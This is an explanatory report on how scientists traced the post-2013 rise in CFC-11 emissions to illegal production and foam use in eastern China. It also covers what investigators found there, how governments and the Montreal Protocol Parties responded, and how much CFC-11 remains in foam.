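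With one region, the result is an average of the prior and the estimate from the data, weighted toward the more certain of the two. Suppose the prior is 4 ± 4 Gg and data from a nearby station imply 10 ± 2 Gg. The inversion gives 8.8 Gg. If the only station is far away and its data imply 10 ± 20 Gg, the result is 4.2 Gg, almost the same as the prior. An inversion can therefore produce an estimate for a region where there is hardly any evidence.

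### Tracing the plumes to eastern China

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two stations close to the suspected sources. One is Gosan, on Jeju Island in South Korea, about 500 km north-east of Shanghai, where the prevailing wind comes from the north-west, according to *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*. The other is Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. CFC-11 concentrations spiked at both stations when air arrived from nearby industrial regions. Members of the team recount in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that the spikes had grown since 2013.

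Over the remote Pacific, the extra CFC-11 in polluted air reached only about 3 ppt. Hu and colleagues report that enhancements just downwind of the emitting regions were 10 to 100 times as large as those in the remote air.

Rigby and colleagues ran four inversions with different wind models and statistical methods, which reduced the risk that one model's errors would determine the result. They estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 13.4 ± 1.7 Gg of CFC-11 a year from 2014 to 2017. This was roughly double the rate from 2008 to 2012, an increase of 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year. Most of the increase came from around the north-eastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team found no significant increase in other eastern Asian countries, or in any other region with enough data to detect one.

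To calculate eastern China's share of the global rise, Rigby and colleagues needed a new global estimate for the same years. NOAA's measurements gave a rise of 17 ± 3 Gg, and those of the other main network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), gave 11 ± 3 Gg. Eastern China's rise of 7 Gg is 41 per cent of the larger figure and 64 per cent of the smaller one, and the team reported a share of "at least 40 to 60 per cent".

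The uncertainty is wider than this range implies, because the regional figure has its own margin of error. A rise of 4 Gg would be 24 per cent of NOAA's figure, while a rise of 10 Gg would be 91 per cent of AGAGE's. The true share may also be higher if unusual winds inflated the global estimate, since the winds should have had less effect on estimates from nearby plumes. If the winds accounted for half of NOAA's 17 Gg, for example, eastern China would be responsible for more than 80 per cent of the real increase.

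### A check using air from Taiwan

*Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan* (Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues, 2020) tested the result with a different method and air from a different place. Every spring from 2014 to 2018, when winds from mainland Asia regularly reach Taiwan, the team filled steel canisters with air on the island's coast. A laboratory at the University of East Anglia in Britain analysed all 135 samples for about 50 gases.

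Concentrations of CFC-11 ranged from 226 to 272 ppt and averaged 3 per cent higher than at Mauna Loa. Adcock and colleagues traced the air back for 12 days with a wind model and divided the surrounding area into 15 regions. CFC-11 tended to be higher when more of the air had passed over East China, with a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation was below 0.3 for every other region. Their East China region included Shandong but not Hebei, which is slightly further north.

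They then estimated emissions by comparing CFC-11 with other gases in the same air. If two gases come from the same area, the ratio between them in the plume should match the ratio between their emissions. For example, suppose each plume contains one extra molecule of CFC-11 for every five extra molecules of chloroform, an industrial chemical. A CFC-11 molecule weighs 1.15 times as much as a chloroform molecule. If eastern China emits 82 Gg of chloroform a year, it must also emit about 19 Gg of CFC-11:

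82 × 0.2 × 1.15 ≈ 19

Adcock and colleagues made seven such estimates, using published emissions of chloroform, carbon tetrachloride, dichloromethane and HCFC-22. The results ranged from 12 to 27 Gg a year and averaged 19 ± 5 Gg, about a quarter of global emissions. Earlier studies had put emissions from China at about 12 Gg a year for 2008 to 2011. The increase was therefore 7 ± 5 Gg a year, about half of the global rise (range 13 to 91 per cent).

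The central figure matches that of Rigby and colleagues almost exactly, but the match is limited evidence that either is right. Some of the seven estimates, like some of the earlier studies, covered eastern China, while others covered the whole country. The samples came only from spring, and the ratios between gases may change with the season. The method also assumes that all the gases came from the same places, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

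The two studies also share some data. Four of the seven estimates relied on chloroform or carbon tetrachloride emissions that other researchers had calculated from measurements at Gosan and, for chloroform, also at Hateruma. An error in how the models represented winds around Gosan could therefore have affected both studies. The Taiwan samples are still good independent evidence that CFC-11 was coming from eastern China, but they are weaker evidence of how much the emissions had increased.

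The traditional process for making CFC-11 also yields CFC-12, which typically makes up 30 to 70 per cent of the output. A factory releasing both gases should have raised the concentrations of both, but CFC-12 levels in Taiwan were close to those at Mauna Loa. Producers may have adjusted the process to make almost pure CFC-11, which Adcock and colleagues describe as difficult but possible. They may also have destroyed the CFC-12 or put it into refrigeration equipment, from which it would leak slowly. The lack of extra CFC-12 is therefore not evidence against new production.

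Adcock and colleagues also compared their figure with forecasts based on reported production and the CFC-11 in China's old foam, which averaged about 5 Gg a year for 2014 to 2018. Measured emissions were 14 Gg a year higher. This gap is twice the increase in emissions since 2008 to 2011, so the increase alone understates the unexplained amount, as it does for the global total.

### Regions without nearby stations

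Even if eastern China caused 60 per cent of the rise, the rest came from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues tried to locate it using NOAA's regular measurements and air samples from long north–south flights over the Pacific and Atlantic, made in 2009–2011 and 2016–2018. The researchers confirmed that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed throughout the lower atmosphere, not only at ground stations. Over the Pacific, the typical decline went from 2.5 ppt a year during the earlier flights to 0.7 ppt a year during the later ones.

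Hu and colleagues attributed 86 per cent of the global rise to Asia, with a range from 59 to 115 per cent. A share above 100 per cent is possible if emissions elsewhere fell. Besides eastern Asia, the most likely contributors were tropical Asia and the temperate part of western Asia. The best estimates showed an increase in each of these areas, but none was statistically significant once all the errors were included. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the rise came from Asia than it is for how the rise was divided within the continent.

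The team also tested how much its results depended on the prior. It ran 23 inversions, and in 18 of them assumed that emissions in one region had risen or fallen by 20 Gg a year. The results for Asia, Europe and North America stayed much the same whatever the assumption, so the measurements largely determined them. The results for South America, Africa and Australia changed with the assumption, as in the earlier example of the distant station. The wider gap between the hemispheres makes a large increase in the south unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

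Several large countries had no suitable station nearby. Rigby's team acknowledges in the Dialogue Earth article that it could not have solved the puzzle if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. The same would have been true of sources in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. Finding no increase there is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. The success in eastern China was also partly luck, because the emissions happened to be upwind of two stations.

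Even in eastern China, the inversions could locate emissions only to within a province or a group of provinces. Shandong alone is larger than England, so investigators on the ground had to identify the particular factories.

The inversions also did not show where the gas was made. A CFC-11 factory has a financial reason to prevent leaks, since it can't sell gas that escapes. According to Adcock and colleagues, most emissions probably come from using the chemical. About 4 per cent of the CFC-11 escapes immediately when manufacturers blow rigid foam for appliances, and about 25 per cent when workers spray the foam onto a surface. A producer could therefore make the gas in one province, or even another country, and sell it to foam makers in Shandong, where most of the early emissions would occur.

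These percentages also mean that production could be much larger than emissions. If the extra 7 Gg a year from eastern China had all come from spraying foam, the sprayers would have used 28 Gg a year. If it had all come from making appliance foam, the manufacturers would have needed 175 Gg a year, half of the world's peak production in the 1980s. Appliance foam is therefore very unlikely to have been the main source.

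### The delay in detection

The excess emissions began around 2013, but the first paper to report them did not appear until May 2018. Some of this delay was hard to avoid. The estimate for 2013 was 59 ± 5 Gg, close to the earlier average of 54 Gg. The first clearly abnormal estimate was for 2014, at 69 ± 2 Gg. Montzka and colleagues' method requires measurements up to the middle of the following year, so they could not have produced the 2014 figure before mid-2015. Unusual winds might still have explained a single high year, but this became much less likely as more high years followed. They submitted their paper in November 2017, and review and publication took another six months.

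Identifying the region took another year. In *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* (2018), a short note on the global finding, Rigby wrote that the next step was to narrow down the location. The team then searched data from stations around the world and found the growing spikes at Gosan and Hateruma.

Those spikes had been in the stations' records since 2013. If someone had regularly used the data to estimate CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, they might have found the increase before the global paper came out. They would still have needed a few years of measurements to be confident, because the increase was only about twice its margin of error even when averaged over four years.

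By the end of 2016, estimated emissions had exceeded their earlier average by a total of about 44 Gg, although unusual winds may account for up to half of this. If the new CFC-11 was going into foam, as seems likely, the foam probably still held several times the amount that had escaped and would leak it over the following decades.

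## What investigators found in China and how governments responded

In 2019, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the new CFC-11 to eastern China, but their air samples could not show which factories, or even which industry, had released it. By then, other investigators had been questioning Chinese foam makers for almost a year.

### What the foam makers admitted

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with branches in Britain and the United States, began investigating soon after Montzka and colleagues published their paper in May 2018. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), its investigators contacted 25 Chinese companies through online business platforms. The companies made rigid polyurethane foam or supplied its ingredients. Twenty-one of them, in ten provinces and cities, replied, and 18 admitted using CFC-11.

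The CFC-11 often came in a ready-mixed liquid, called "white agent" in the trade, that also contains flame retardants and other additives. A foam maker who buys the mixture never has to handle pure CFC-11, and an inspector has to test the mixture to know which blowing agent it contains.

The companies told EIA that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. They also seemed to have little fear of inspectors. EIA's Avipsa Mahapatra told UPI (2018) that the companies had been "quite blasé" about confirming that they used it. Staff at a factory in Hebei said they received tips about central government inspections and hid the materials beforehand.

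EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that using CFC-11 was common practice across the industry and could explain most of the unexpected emissions. Yang's *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (2024) gives EIA's estimate of China's emissions as 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. This is close to the global rise of 13,000 tonnes a year that Montzka and colleagues had calculated.

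Companies rarely confess to offences they have not committed, but a supplier may exaggerate what it can deliver to someone it thinks is a customer. In November, EIA (2018) reduced this doubt with laboratory tests of foam from companies it had already investigated. The samples came from three companies, according to Caixin, and all contained CFC-11.

The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common the practice was. Eighteen of 21 companies is 86 per cent, but EIA approached companies it could find online, where some traders openly advertised CFC-11, so the sample was not random. One company said it was the region's largest supplier of polyols, the main ingredient of white agent, and used CFC-11 in 90 to 95 per cent of its production. A few such suppliers could account for a large share of the total, but EIA had only the company's word for these figures. EIA also knew the atmospheric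 estimate when it calculated its own, so the match between them only weakly supports either.

Chris Buckley and Henry Fountain of *The New York Times* reported similar admissions in June 2018, in an article that Pulse Kenya republished as *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to china*. They visited Xingfu, a town in Shandong with around 1,700 businesses involved in making cooking and refrigeration equipment. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory there, told them he had chosen the cheaper foam agent to survive and that nobody had checked what he used. During the interview, four officials came in and ordered the factory to close.

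The reporters also found official documents that predate the atmospheric discovery. These are better evidence than interviews because the officials who wrote them could not have been trying to explain the discovery. In 2015, officials said Shandong had closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical since 2013. In 2016, a Shandong environment office described "quite vigorous" illegal production of CFC-11. A year later Shao Changying, an environment official in the province, wrote that the foam industry was still using a large volume of it.

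One Shandong company made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012, according to Caixin. At a steady rate, it would have made about 900 tonnes in 2012, while governments worldwide reported a total of about 300 tonnes for that year. Most of its output must therefore have been missing from the reported figures. The case also shows that illegal production in China began before global emissions started to rise.

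### The expert task force

In November 2018, the Parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) where the gas could have come from. The panel set up a task force of 22 experts, with Montzka and Rigby among its consultants. Its members included David Sherry, a British expert on ozone chemicals, and Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, who had both publicly questioned whether Chinese foam could be responsible for so much CFC-11.

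TEAP (2019) concluded that somebody had probably resumed using new CFC-11 in closed-cell foam, the rigid kind used for insulation. China's main legal blowing agent for such foam was HCFC-141b, a less harmful substitute that the Protocol also restricts. It became scarcer and more expensive as the limits on HCFCs tightened from 2013, which made a return to CFC-11 plausible. China reported to the task force that its consumption of HCFC-141b fell from 63,570 tonnes in 2011 to 36,439 in 2017, while its output of polyurethane foam rose from 1.35 million to 1.73 million tonnes.

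China's environmental rules had contributed to this demand. The government wanted better-insulated buildings, which require more foam. Shao wrote that the surging price of HCFC-141b had encouraged some manufacturers to return to black-market CFC-11 instead of trying newer alternatives.

Returning to CFC-11 was easy because foam makers could keep their equipment and needed to change their recipes only slightly. The task force's foam experts received a copy of an offer to sell CFC-11 at $2,200 a tonne and saw other offers online. Stephen Andersen, a former EPA official, told the *Times* that there were cheaper legal alternatives, but small manufacturers in China seemed not to know about them or were unwilling to pay to convert their equipment.

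The task force considered many other explanations and thought them unlikely:

| Possible source | Main reason for doubting it |
|---|---|
| Old foam | Expected emissions were too low in every region, even in extreme scenarios |
| Large air-conditioning units (chillers) | Few CFC-11 units remained, and most were near the end of their lives |
| Flexible foam, such as cushions | Methylene chloride is a much cheaper blowing agent |
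| Aerosols | Hydrocarbon propellants are much cheaper |
| Feedstock | No country had reported making CFC-11 for this purpose since 2009 |
| Accidental production in other chemical plants | About 1 tonne a year or less worldwide |
| Volcanoes, burning fuel or rubbish | The amounts are small and would not explain a sudden rise |

The task force estimated that 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year would account for the unexpected emissions worldwide. That amount is several times the rise in emissions because most of the gas stays in the foam.

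Investigators had more difficulty determining who could have made so much CFC-11. The task force described "micro-scale" plants, which use minimal equipment and can make 100 to 2,000 tonnes of low-grade CFC-11 a year. Supplying the whole amount would take 20 to 35 of the largest such plants or 400 to 700 of the smallest. The task force thought it unlikely that these plants alone were responsible.

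The other main possibility was that large factories had used spare capacity meant for HCFC-22 or HFC-32, two common refrigerants. A factory able to make 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year could instead make 20,000 to 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11. But after governments sent more information, the task force decided that secret production at HCFC-22 plants was also unlikely, because inspectors monitor them. It still listed this route among the most likely, but only because it was technically feasible. The task force was much more confident about how the gas was used than about who made it.

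In its final report, the task force also dropped a statement from its preliminary report that large companies that blend foam ingredients were unlikely to risk their reputations by knowingly using CFC-11. It cited Volkswagen and Enron as large companies that had knowingly broken the rules.

CFC-11 producers normally start with carbon tetrachloride, and the reaction requires at least 1.12 tonnes of it for each tonne of CFC-11. The task force estimated the total requirement at 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes a year, with the higher figures applying if the plants also made CFC-12. Factories that make the industrial chemicals dichloromethane and chloroform inevitably produce some carbon tetrachloride. Of the countries and regions with such factories, only China had enough spare capacity to supply large-scale CFC-11 production. This fits the other evidence against China but does not show that anyone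 used the capacity.

Some of the CFC-11 may also have left China in foam ingredients. Between 2012 and 2016, China exported 415,000 tonnes of "other polyether materials" and 128,000 tonnes of polyurethane materials, and EIA saw a strong possibility that some contained CFC-11. Customs records do not support this. The most recent CFC-11 seizure on the treaty's list was of four cylinders, weighing 50 kilograms in total, in Turkmenistan in 2014. But the records are weak evidence against such exports, because smugglers could label a drum of ingredients as containing HCFC-141b, and even the buyer might not know what was in it.

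### What Chinese inspectors found

At first, the Chinese government rejected EIA's findings. EIA gave it the names of 19 companies in June and July 2018 and then distributed *Blowing It* at a meeting of the Parties' working group in July. According to Yang, who attended, China's delegates replied that inspectors had found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine of the companies, were awaiting test results for one and were still investigating the other nine. They also said that the report contained "baseless accusations" and that EIA had gathered its evidence illegally. By November, China had acknowledged that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak".

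From August to October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies throughout China and tested products from 394 of them. They found CFC-11 at ten companies. China described the later results in its *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated to the Parties. After laboratories retested the samples, the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000.

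A second campaign, from June to August 2019, focused on 11 provinces and cities. Inspectors visited 656 companies and tested products from 322. Portable detectors apparently found CFC-11 in samples from 37 of these companies, or 11 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent of those tested in 2018. Laboratories had not yet confirmed the results, and the inspectors may have chosen companies that looked more suspicious. Even so, the second campaign suggests that the first missed a good deal.

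Inspectors also found three secret production sites:

- In July 2018, a workshop behind a seafood processor in Dandong, Liaoning province, contained two sets of production equipment and 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, but no production records.
- In the same month, an idle plant in Mengzhou, Henan province, contained 32.6 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11.
- In May 2019, an idle workshop in Bo'ai County, also in Henan, contained about 70 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 13 tonnes of CFC-11.

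The authorities dismantled or destroyed the sites and opened criminal cases. When China submitted its report in October 2019, the police had arrested two people in the Bo'ai case, and the five suspects in the Mengzhou case were free on bail.

The best-documented user was the Minghe Company. Cooling Post reports that an unannounced inspection during the 2019 campaign found the company had illegally bought and used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11. This was about 20 times the amount inspectors had seized at the three production sites. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that, weeks before the campaign, a centre within the environment ministry had announced that significant consumption of CFC-11 in China was "impossible".

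EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* reports that a court fined the company 700,000 yuan ($100,000) and confiscated 1.4 million yuan of profits. Despite the title, it was not the first criminal case, since Shandong officials had mentioned two convictions in 2015. The confiscation only took back what the company had gained, so the real financial penalty was the fine, about $120 per tonne of CFC-11. That was roughly 5 per cent of the price in the offer the task force had seen.

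### Why the seizures were so small

The amounts that inspectors found are tiny compared with what the emissions required:

| | Tonnes of CFC-11 |
|---|---|
| Seized at the three production sites, 2018–2019 | 42.9 |
| Destroyed after earlier cases, 2010 to mid-2018 | About 84 |
| Used by the Minghe Company | 849.5 |
| Made by one Shandong company, 2011–2012 | 1,102 |
| Rise in emissions from eastern China, per year | 7,000 ± 3,000 |
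| New production needed worldwide, per year | 40,000–70,000 |

Seizures understate production because inspectors find only what is on the site that day. The Shandong company made about 3 tonnes a day, and a plant of that size would take ten days to produce the 29.9 tonnes found in Mengzhou. The carbon tetrachloride at Dandong would have been enough to make about another 130 tonnes of CFC-11. Without production records, nobody could tell how much the workshop had already sold.

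Inspectors had probably also missed other plants. Liu Le, a refrigeration expert in Shandong, told the *Times* that illegal producers made CFC-11 until they were discovered, then moved elsewhere. Many had no business registration or even a name. Producers also had three months' warning from the scientific paper and the press reports before the first national campaign began in August 2018.

Chinese experts argued instead that the atmospheric estimate was too high. Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration told Caixin that it could be wrong by nearly 50 per cent because there were too few measuring stations. Rigby replied that the team had already allowed for such uncertainty, and that a much smaller increase could hardly explain the measurements. Even an error that large would not close the gap. If emissions rose by only 4,000 tonnes a year, all from spraying foam, the process with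 the highest immediate losses, companies would still have used about 16,000 tonnes.

Hu questioned who could be using tens of thousands of tonnes of illegal CFC-11 without anyone noticing. At the task force's estimate, the illegal market worldwide would have been larger than China's legal consumption of HCFC-141b in 2017. China's submission also shows foam makers turning to legal alternatives such as cyclopentane and water. At the typical proportions China gave, the legal blowing agents would have been enough for about 24 per cent more polyol mixture in 2017 than in 2011. Foam production grew by 28 per cent over the same period, which suggests that foam makers used little CFC-11.

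This is a serious argument, but it depends on the market data being complete. China based its figures largely on legal producers' sales and on what companies said they used. A foam maker that secretly bought CFC-11 would have had reason to hide both the purchase and the foam, so its production might not appear in the figures.

Several experts suggested to Caixin that the gas came from demolished buildings or imported scrap refrigerators. Rigby's team had considered demolition and found it too slow to explain the increase. Emissions from eastern China had risen more in four or five years than demolition was forecast to raise global emissions in about 20 years. The task force also concluded that old foam in north-east Asia did not contain enough CFC-11 to explain the emissions.

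The CFC-11 seized at the three secret plants was only about 0.1 per cent of the task force's lowest estimate for a single year, so the plants provide very little evidence of who made the rest. Yang takes their small size as a sign that there was no widespread return to CFC production, but the rest may have come from many more small plants, a few large factories or both. Chinese authorities have not publicly identified any large factory as a source.

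### New controls on raw materials and producers

China also tried to cut off the supply of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 Chinese companies made it as a by-product, compared with thousands of small foam businesses, so officials could watch all 16. The ministry began sending supervisors to them in June 2019. By the end of September, it had sent 320 people in seven two-week rounds, with somebody present every day. It also required the companies to install equipment to measure their carbon tetrachloride output continuously. Seven had done so by September, and the rest had until the end of the year.

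These controls could miss diversion within factories that make several chemicals. The task force noted that a company could divert carbon tetrachloride from a legal process to a CFC-11 production line without it leaving the site. Inspectors therefore need to check how the company uses the chemical as well as how much it makes.

The ministry had distributed 30 portable detectors by September 2019 to help inspectors recognise CFC-11, and planned to add 20 more by the end of the year. It had also built six regional laboratories. Ten HCFC-22 producers, which had a commercial interest in stopping illegal competition, set up a hotline and offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information. The government planned to build its own stations to monitor ozone-depleting gases in the air from 2021.

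China also had to clarify and strengthen its law. It had banned production without a permit, and in September 2019 the ministry clarified that the ban covered chemicals China had already phased out, for which no company could get a permit. The government also planned to finalize tougher penalties in 2020, but according to Yang it did not amend the main regulation until 2024.

### How the Parties responded

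In June 2018, UNEP called for "decisive action" on illegal production in its *UN Environment statement on sources of CFC emissions* (2018) and asked for more research into other causes. The Parties discussed the matter at the July working group, at the European Union's request. Yang quotes a summary of the discussion in which Samoa's representative said that cheating by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states. Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. This hinted at a financial penalty, but the Parties did not act on it.

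In November, the Parties adopted UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, which did not mention China. They asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate the emissions, and asked every Party to enforce the ban on CFC-11 and tell the secretariat about any possible breach that could have contributed to them.

A year later, the Parties had the task force's report and the evidence from Rigby and colleagues, but still did not name a country. In UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any Party that learned it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances "without undue delay". They encouraged governments to prevent companies from diverting feedstock into illegal production. They also asked scientists for ways to warn them earlier about unexpected emissions, after one Party expressed alarm that outsiders had discovered the problem.

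The Multilateral Fund had paid China to close its CFC factories, under agreements that allowed outside checks. Verifiers required documentary evidence, including photographs or video, that workers had dismantled the key equipment at plants that had to close. They compared production logs with sales and raw-material records at plants allowed to keep making exempt chemicals. These checks work well for known factories but cannot detect unregistered ones.

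The Fund already knew about this weakness. A 2004 evaluation described how Chinese authorities had closed illegal CFC plants with capacities of 100 to 200 tonnes a year, usually after legal producers reported disturbances in the market. In 2019, the task force asked for evidence that China had dismantled the factories it closed between 2003 and 2013. China replied that it was still collecting the verification reports.

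After the new emissions came to light, the Fund's Executive Committee discussed at length how it monitors and verifies compliance, according to UNEP. In late 2019, under the committee's decision 83/41, China submitted a progress report on its inspections, legal changes and monitoring. Yang found that China avoided formal blame or penalty.

### The penalties available

The Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties did not apply, because China had been a Party since 1991. The Parties would have had to use the non-compliance procedure instead. Their 1992 indicative list of measures for such cases includes assistance, formal cautions and the suspension of a Party's rights under the treaty. Suspension can affect trade or access to the Fund, so in principle the Parties could have imposed on China some of the restrictions they impose on non-parties.

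Governments used none of these measures against China. The task force reported in September 2019 that there had been no non-compliance proceedings or reports about the unexpected CFC-11 emissions.

The Protocol limits production and consumption, but the measured emissions could not establish how much CFC-11 had been made in Chinese factories. The CFC-11 that China seized was easier to measure, but if China destroyed it with an approved technology, it no longer counted towards the country's production total.

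The Shandong company's 1,102 tonnes would have made a stronger case. Chinese authorities had established the amount themselves, and China's limit was zero at the time. Production counts towards a country's total even if its government did not approve it. The Parties could therefore have asked China why it had not reported this CFC-11 without first settling how much of the later emissions came from China.

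They also had reasons not to punish China. By the end of 2018 it was inspecting factories and reporting the results, and a formal case might have made it less cooperative. Suspending money from the Fund could also have backfired, since Chinese companies rely on it to help replace HCFCs. Without that help, more foam makers might have found illegal CFC-11 attractive as HCFC-141b became scarcer.

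## Whether the emissions stopped and what monitoring still misses

CFC-11 emissions fell soon after the discovery became public. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that the global total dropped by 18 ± 6 Gg from 2018 to 2019, or about a quarter. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park, Luke Western and colleagues worked back from the pollution plumes reaching two stations in eastern Asia and found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their old level. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) summarises both sets of results:

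| Period | Global emissions (Gg a year) | Eastern China (Gg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2018 | About the same as 2014–2017 | Between the 2014–2017 and 2019 levels |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Most of the 10 Gg uncertainty in the global totals comes from uncertainty about CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime, which hardly affects the difference between 2018 and 2019.

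Unusual winds had been the main rival explanation for part of the earlier rise in emissions, and they could have exaggerated the fall too. Montzka's team fed a smooth history of emissions into two three-dimensional models that reproduced the real winds, then used the simple box method to calculate emissions from the models' concentrations, as if these were measurements. Because the input was smooth, any bumps in the result had to come from the winds, and the team subtracted them from the real estimates. This reduced the fall from 21 to 17 Gg, measured against the 2014–2018 average. After the correction, the team also attributed less of the 2014–2016 increase to the winds than it had in its first paper.

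The raw measurements also point to a drop in emissions. By late 2019 and early 2020, the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1.0 per cent (about 2.3 ppt) a year, faster than at any time since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres shrank from 2.9 to 2.1 ppt. At Mauna Loa, polluted air from eastern Asia still contained extra HCFC-22 and dichloromethane in autumn 2019, but it no longer contained measurable extra CFC-11. These changes came before the Covid-19 pandemic slowed industry in early 2020.

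### When production fell

Emissions of two other gases roughly indicate when the factories cut back. Carbon tetrachloride is the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12 usually forms alongside CFC-11. Both gases can escape at the factory, while most CFC-11 escapes later, when foam makers use it. A drop in production should therefore reduce emissions of the other two gases before it reduces emissions of CFC-11.

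In eastern China, emissions of CFC-12 fell first, followed by carbon tetrachloride and then CFC-11. The Scientific Assessment Panel reviewed the evidence at the Parties' request in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). It found that CFC-12 emissions from the region dropped suddenly in about 2016. Carbon tetrachloride emissions rose from 6.0 ± 1.4 Gg a year in 2011–2012 to 10 ± 2 Gg a year in 2014–2017, then began to fall in about 2017. CFC-11 emissions were partly down in 2018 and returned to their earlier level only in 2019.

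The review attributed the region's extra CFC-11 to new production and use. Its authors included Yao Bo, and its advisory group included Hu Jianxin, two of the Chinese experts who had questioned the earlier findings.

If the two related gases are a good guide, production in eastern China was already falling a year or more before Montzka's first paper came out in May 2018. A complete stop in 2017 is hard to believe, though, and a partial fall in 2016 and 2017 followed by a steeper one fits the evidence better. After a complete stop, foam makers could have gone on using CFC-11 they had in stock, but they would have needed a lot of it. If eastern China emitted 10 Gg in 2018, halfway between the earlier level and that of 2019, the extra 5 Gg would have come mostly from blowing foam, which releases 17 to 50 per cent of the gas at once. That would have required 10,000 to 29,000 tonnes from stock.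 Inspectors also found CFC-11 and its raw material at a secret workshop in Bo'ai in May 2019.

The two gases are imperfect guides, however. Producers may have changed their process to make less CFC-12 while making as much CFC-11 as before. Carbon tetrachloride has many legal uses and leaks from all of them, so its emissions can change for other reasons. The matching location does help. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* found signs of a new source after 2012 in Shandong, the same province where much of the extra CFC-11 came from.

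The timing complicates the usual account of what ended the emissions. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the scientific studies and the investigations with leading the Chinese government to crack down. Montzka and colleagues also think tougher enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, was probably responsible. The global figures do fit this account well, because emissions were still high in 2018 and the gap between the hemispheres began to narrow only in the middle of that year.

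Publicity in 2018 can't have started the decline in CFC-11 emissions, which began in 2016 or 2017. Something else must have reduced production first, perhaps local enforcement, since Shandong had been closing illegal CFC plants since 2013. Those earlier closures had not prevented the rise in emissions, so the national campaigns may still have mattered a great deal by ending a trade that would otherwise have recovered. We can't tell how large emissions would have been in 2019 without the publicity.

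### How much CFC-11 was made and how much is left

To estimate illegal CFC-11 production, scientists need to know how much of the gas old foam and equipment would have released anyway, and what share of the newly made gas escaped straight away. Both numbers are very uncertain.

Montzka's team calculated expected emissions by extending the slow decline of 2002 to 2012 to 2019. This gave 42 ± 3 or 48 ± 4 Gg for 2019, depending on which model they used to correct for the winds. TEAP's inventory of old products gave much lower expected emissions, and therefore a much larger illegal excess. In TEAP's "most likely" scenario, the share of the bank escaping each year fell from 3.6 per cent in 2010 to 1.4 per cent in 2020.

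Much of that drop came from TEAP's assumption that large air-conditioning units last 25 years, which meant the last ones containing CFC-11 would have gone out of use by about 2012. Montzka and colleagues cited lifetime estimates of 30 years for Brazil and 40 for India. When they assumed 35 years, and 10 per cent more production before 2010, the release rate stayed near 3 per cent and the expected emissions roughly matched the extended trend. They therefore preferred an estimate of 17 to 37 Gg a year for the excess from 2014 to 2018. The assumed lifetime of air-conditioning units can change the estimate of illegal production by tens of thousands of tonnes a year.

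The second number depends on how carefully people worked. The team assumed that between 4 and 10 per cent of the CFC-11 escaped while factories made it, and between 17 and 50 per cent while foam makers used it. The upper figure allows for sloppy practice. Chipperfield and colleagues put the total excess up to 2019 at 120 to 440 Gg. The table takes the lower of these totals and shows how much the result varies with the share that escaped early, ignoring the slow leaks from new foam:

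| Share that escaped early | CFC-11 made (Gg) | Left in foam (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 80 |
| 40% | 300 | 180 |
| 25% | 480 | 360 |

The same measured emissions can therefore imply a bank more than four times as large. Combining the two uncertainties, Montzka's team estimated that secret factories made an average of 25 to 100 Gg of CFC-11 a year from 2013 to 2018, and that 90 to 725 Gg of that CFC-11 was still in foam at the end of 2019.

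Some combinations of assumptions gave production of up to 160 Gg a year. The team considered this less likely, partly because all the Article 5 countries together had reported only 47 Gg in their peak year, 1997. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the upper part of the range the team accepted, since 100 Gg is more than twice the 1997 figure.

The estimate for eastern China also supports the lower end. Park's team calculated from the emissions of all three gases that the region's bank was 75 Gg (46 to 112) larger in 2019 than before 2013. Eastern China accounted for about half of the world's excess emissions. If foam makers elsewhere lost a similar share of their gas, the addition to the global bank would be about 150 Gg (92 to 224), far below 725 Gg.

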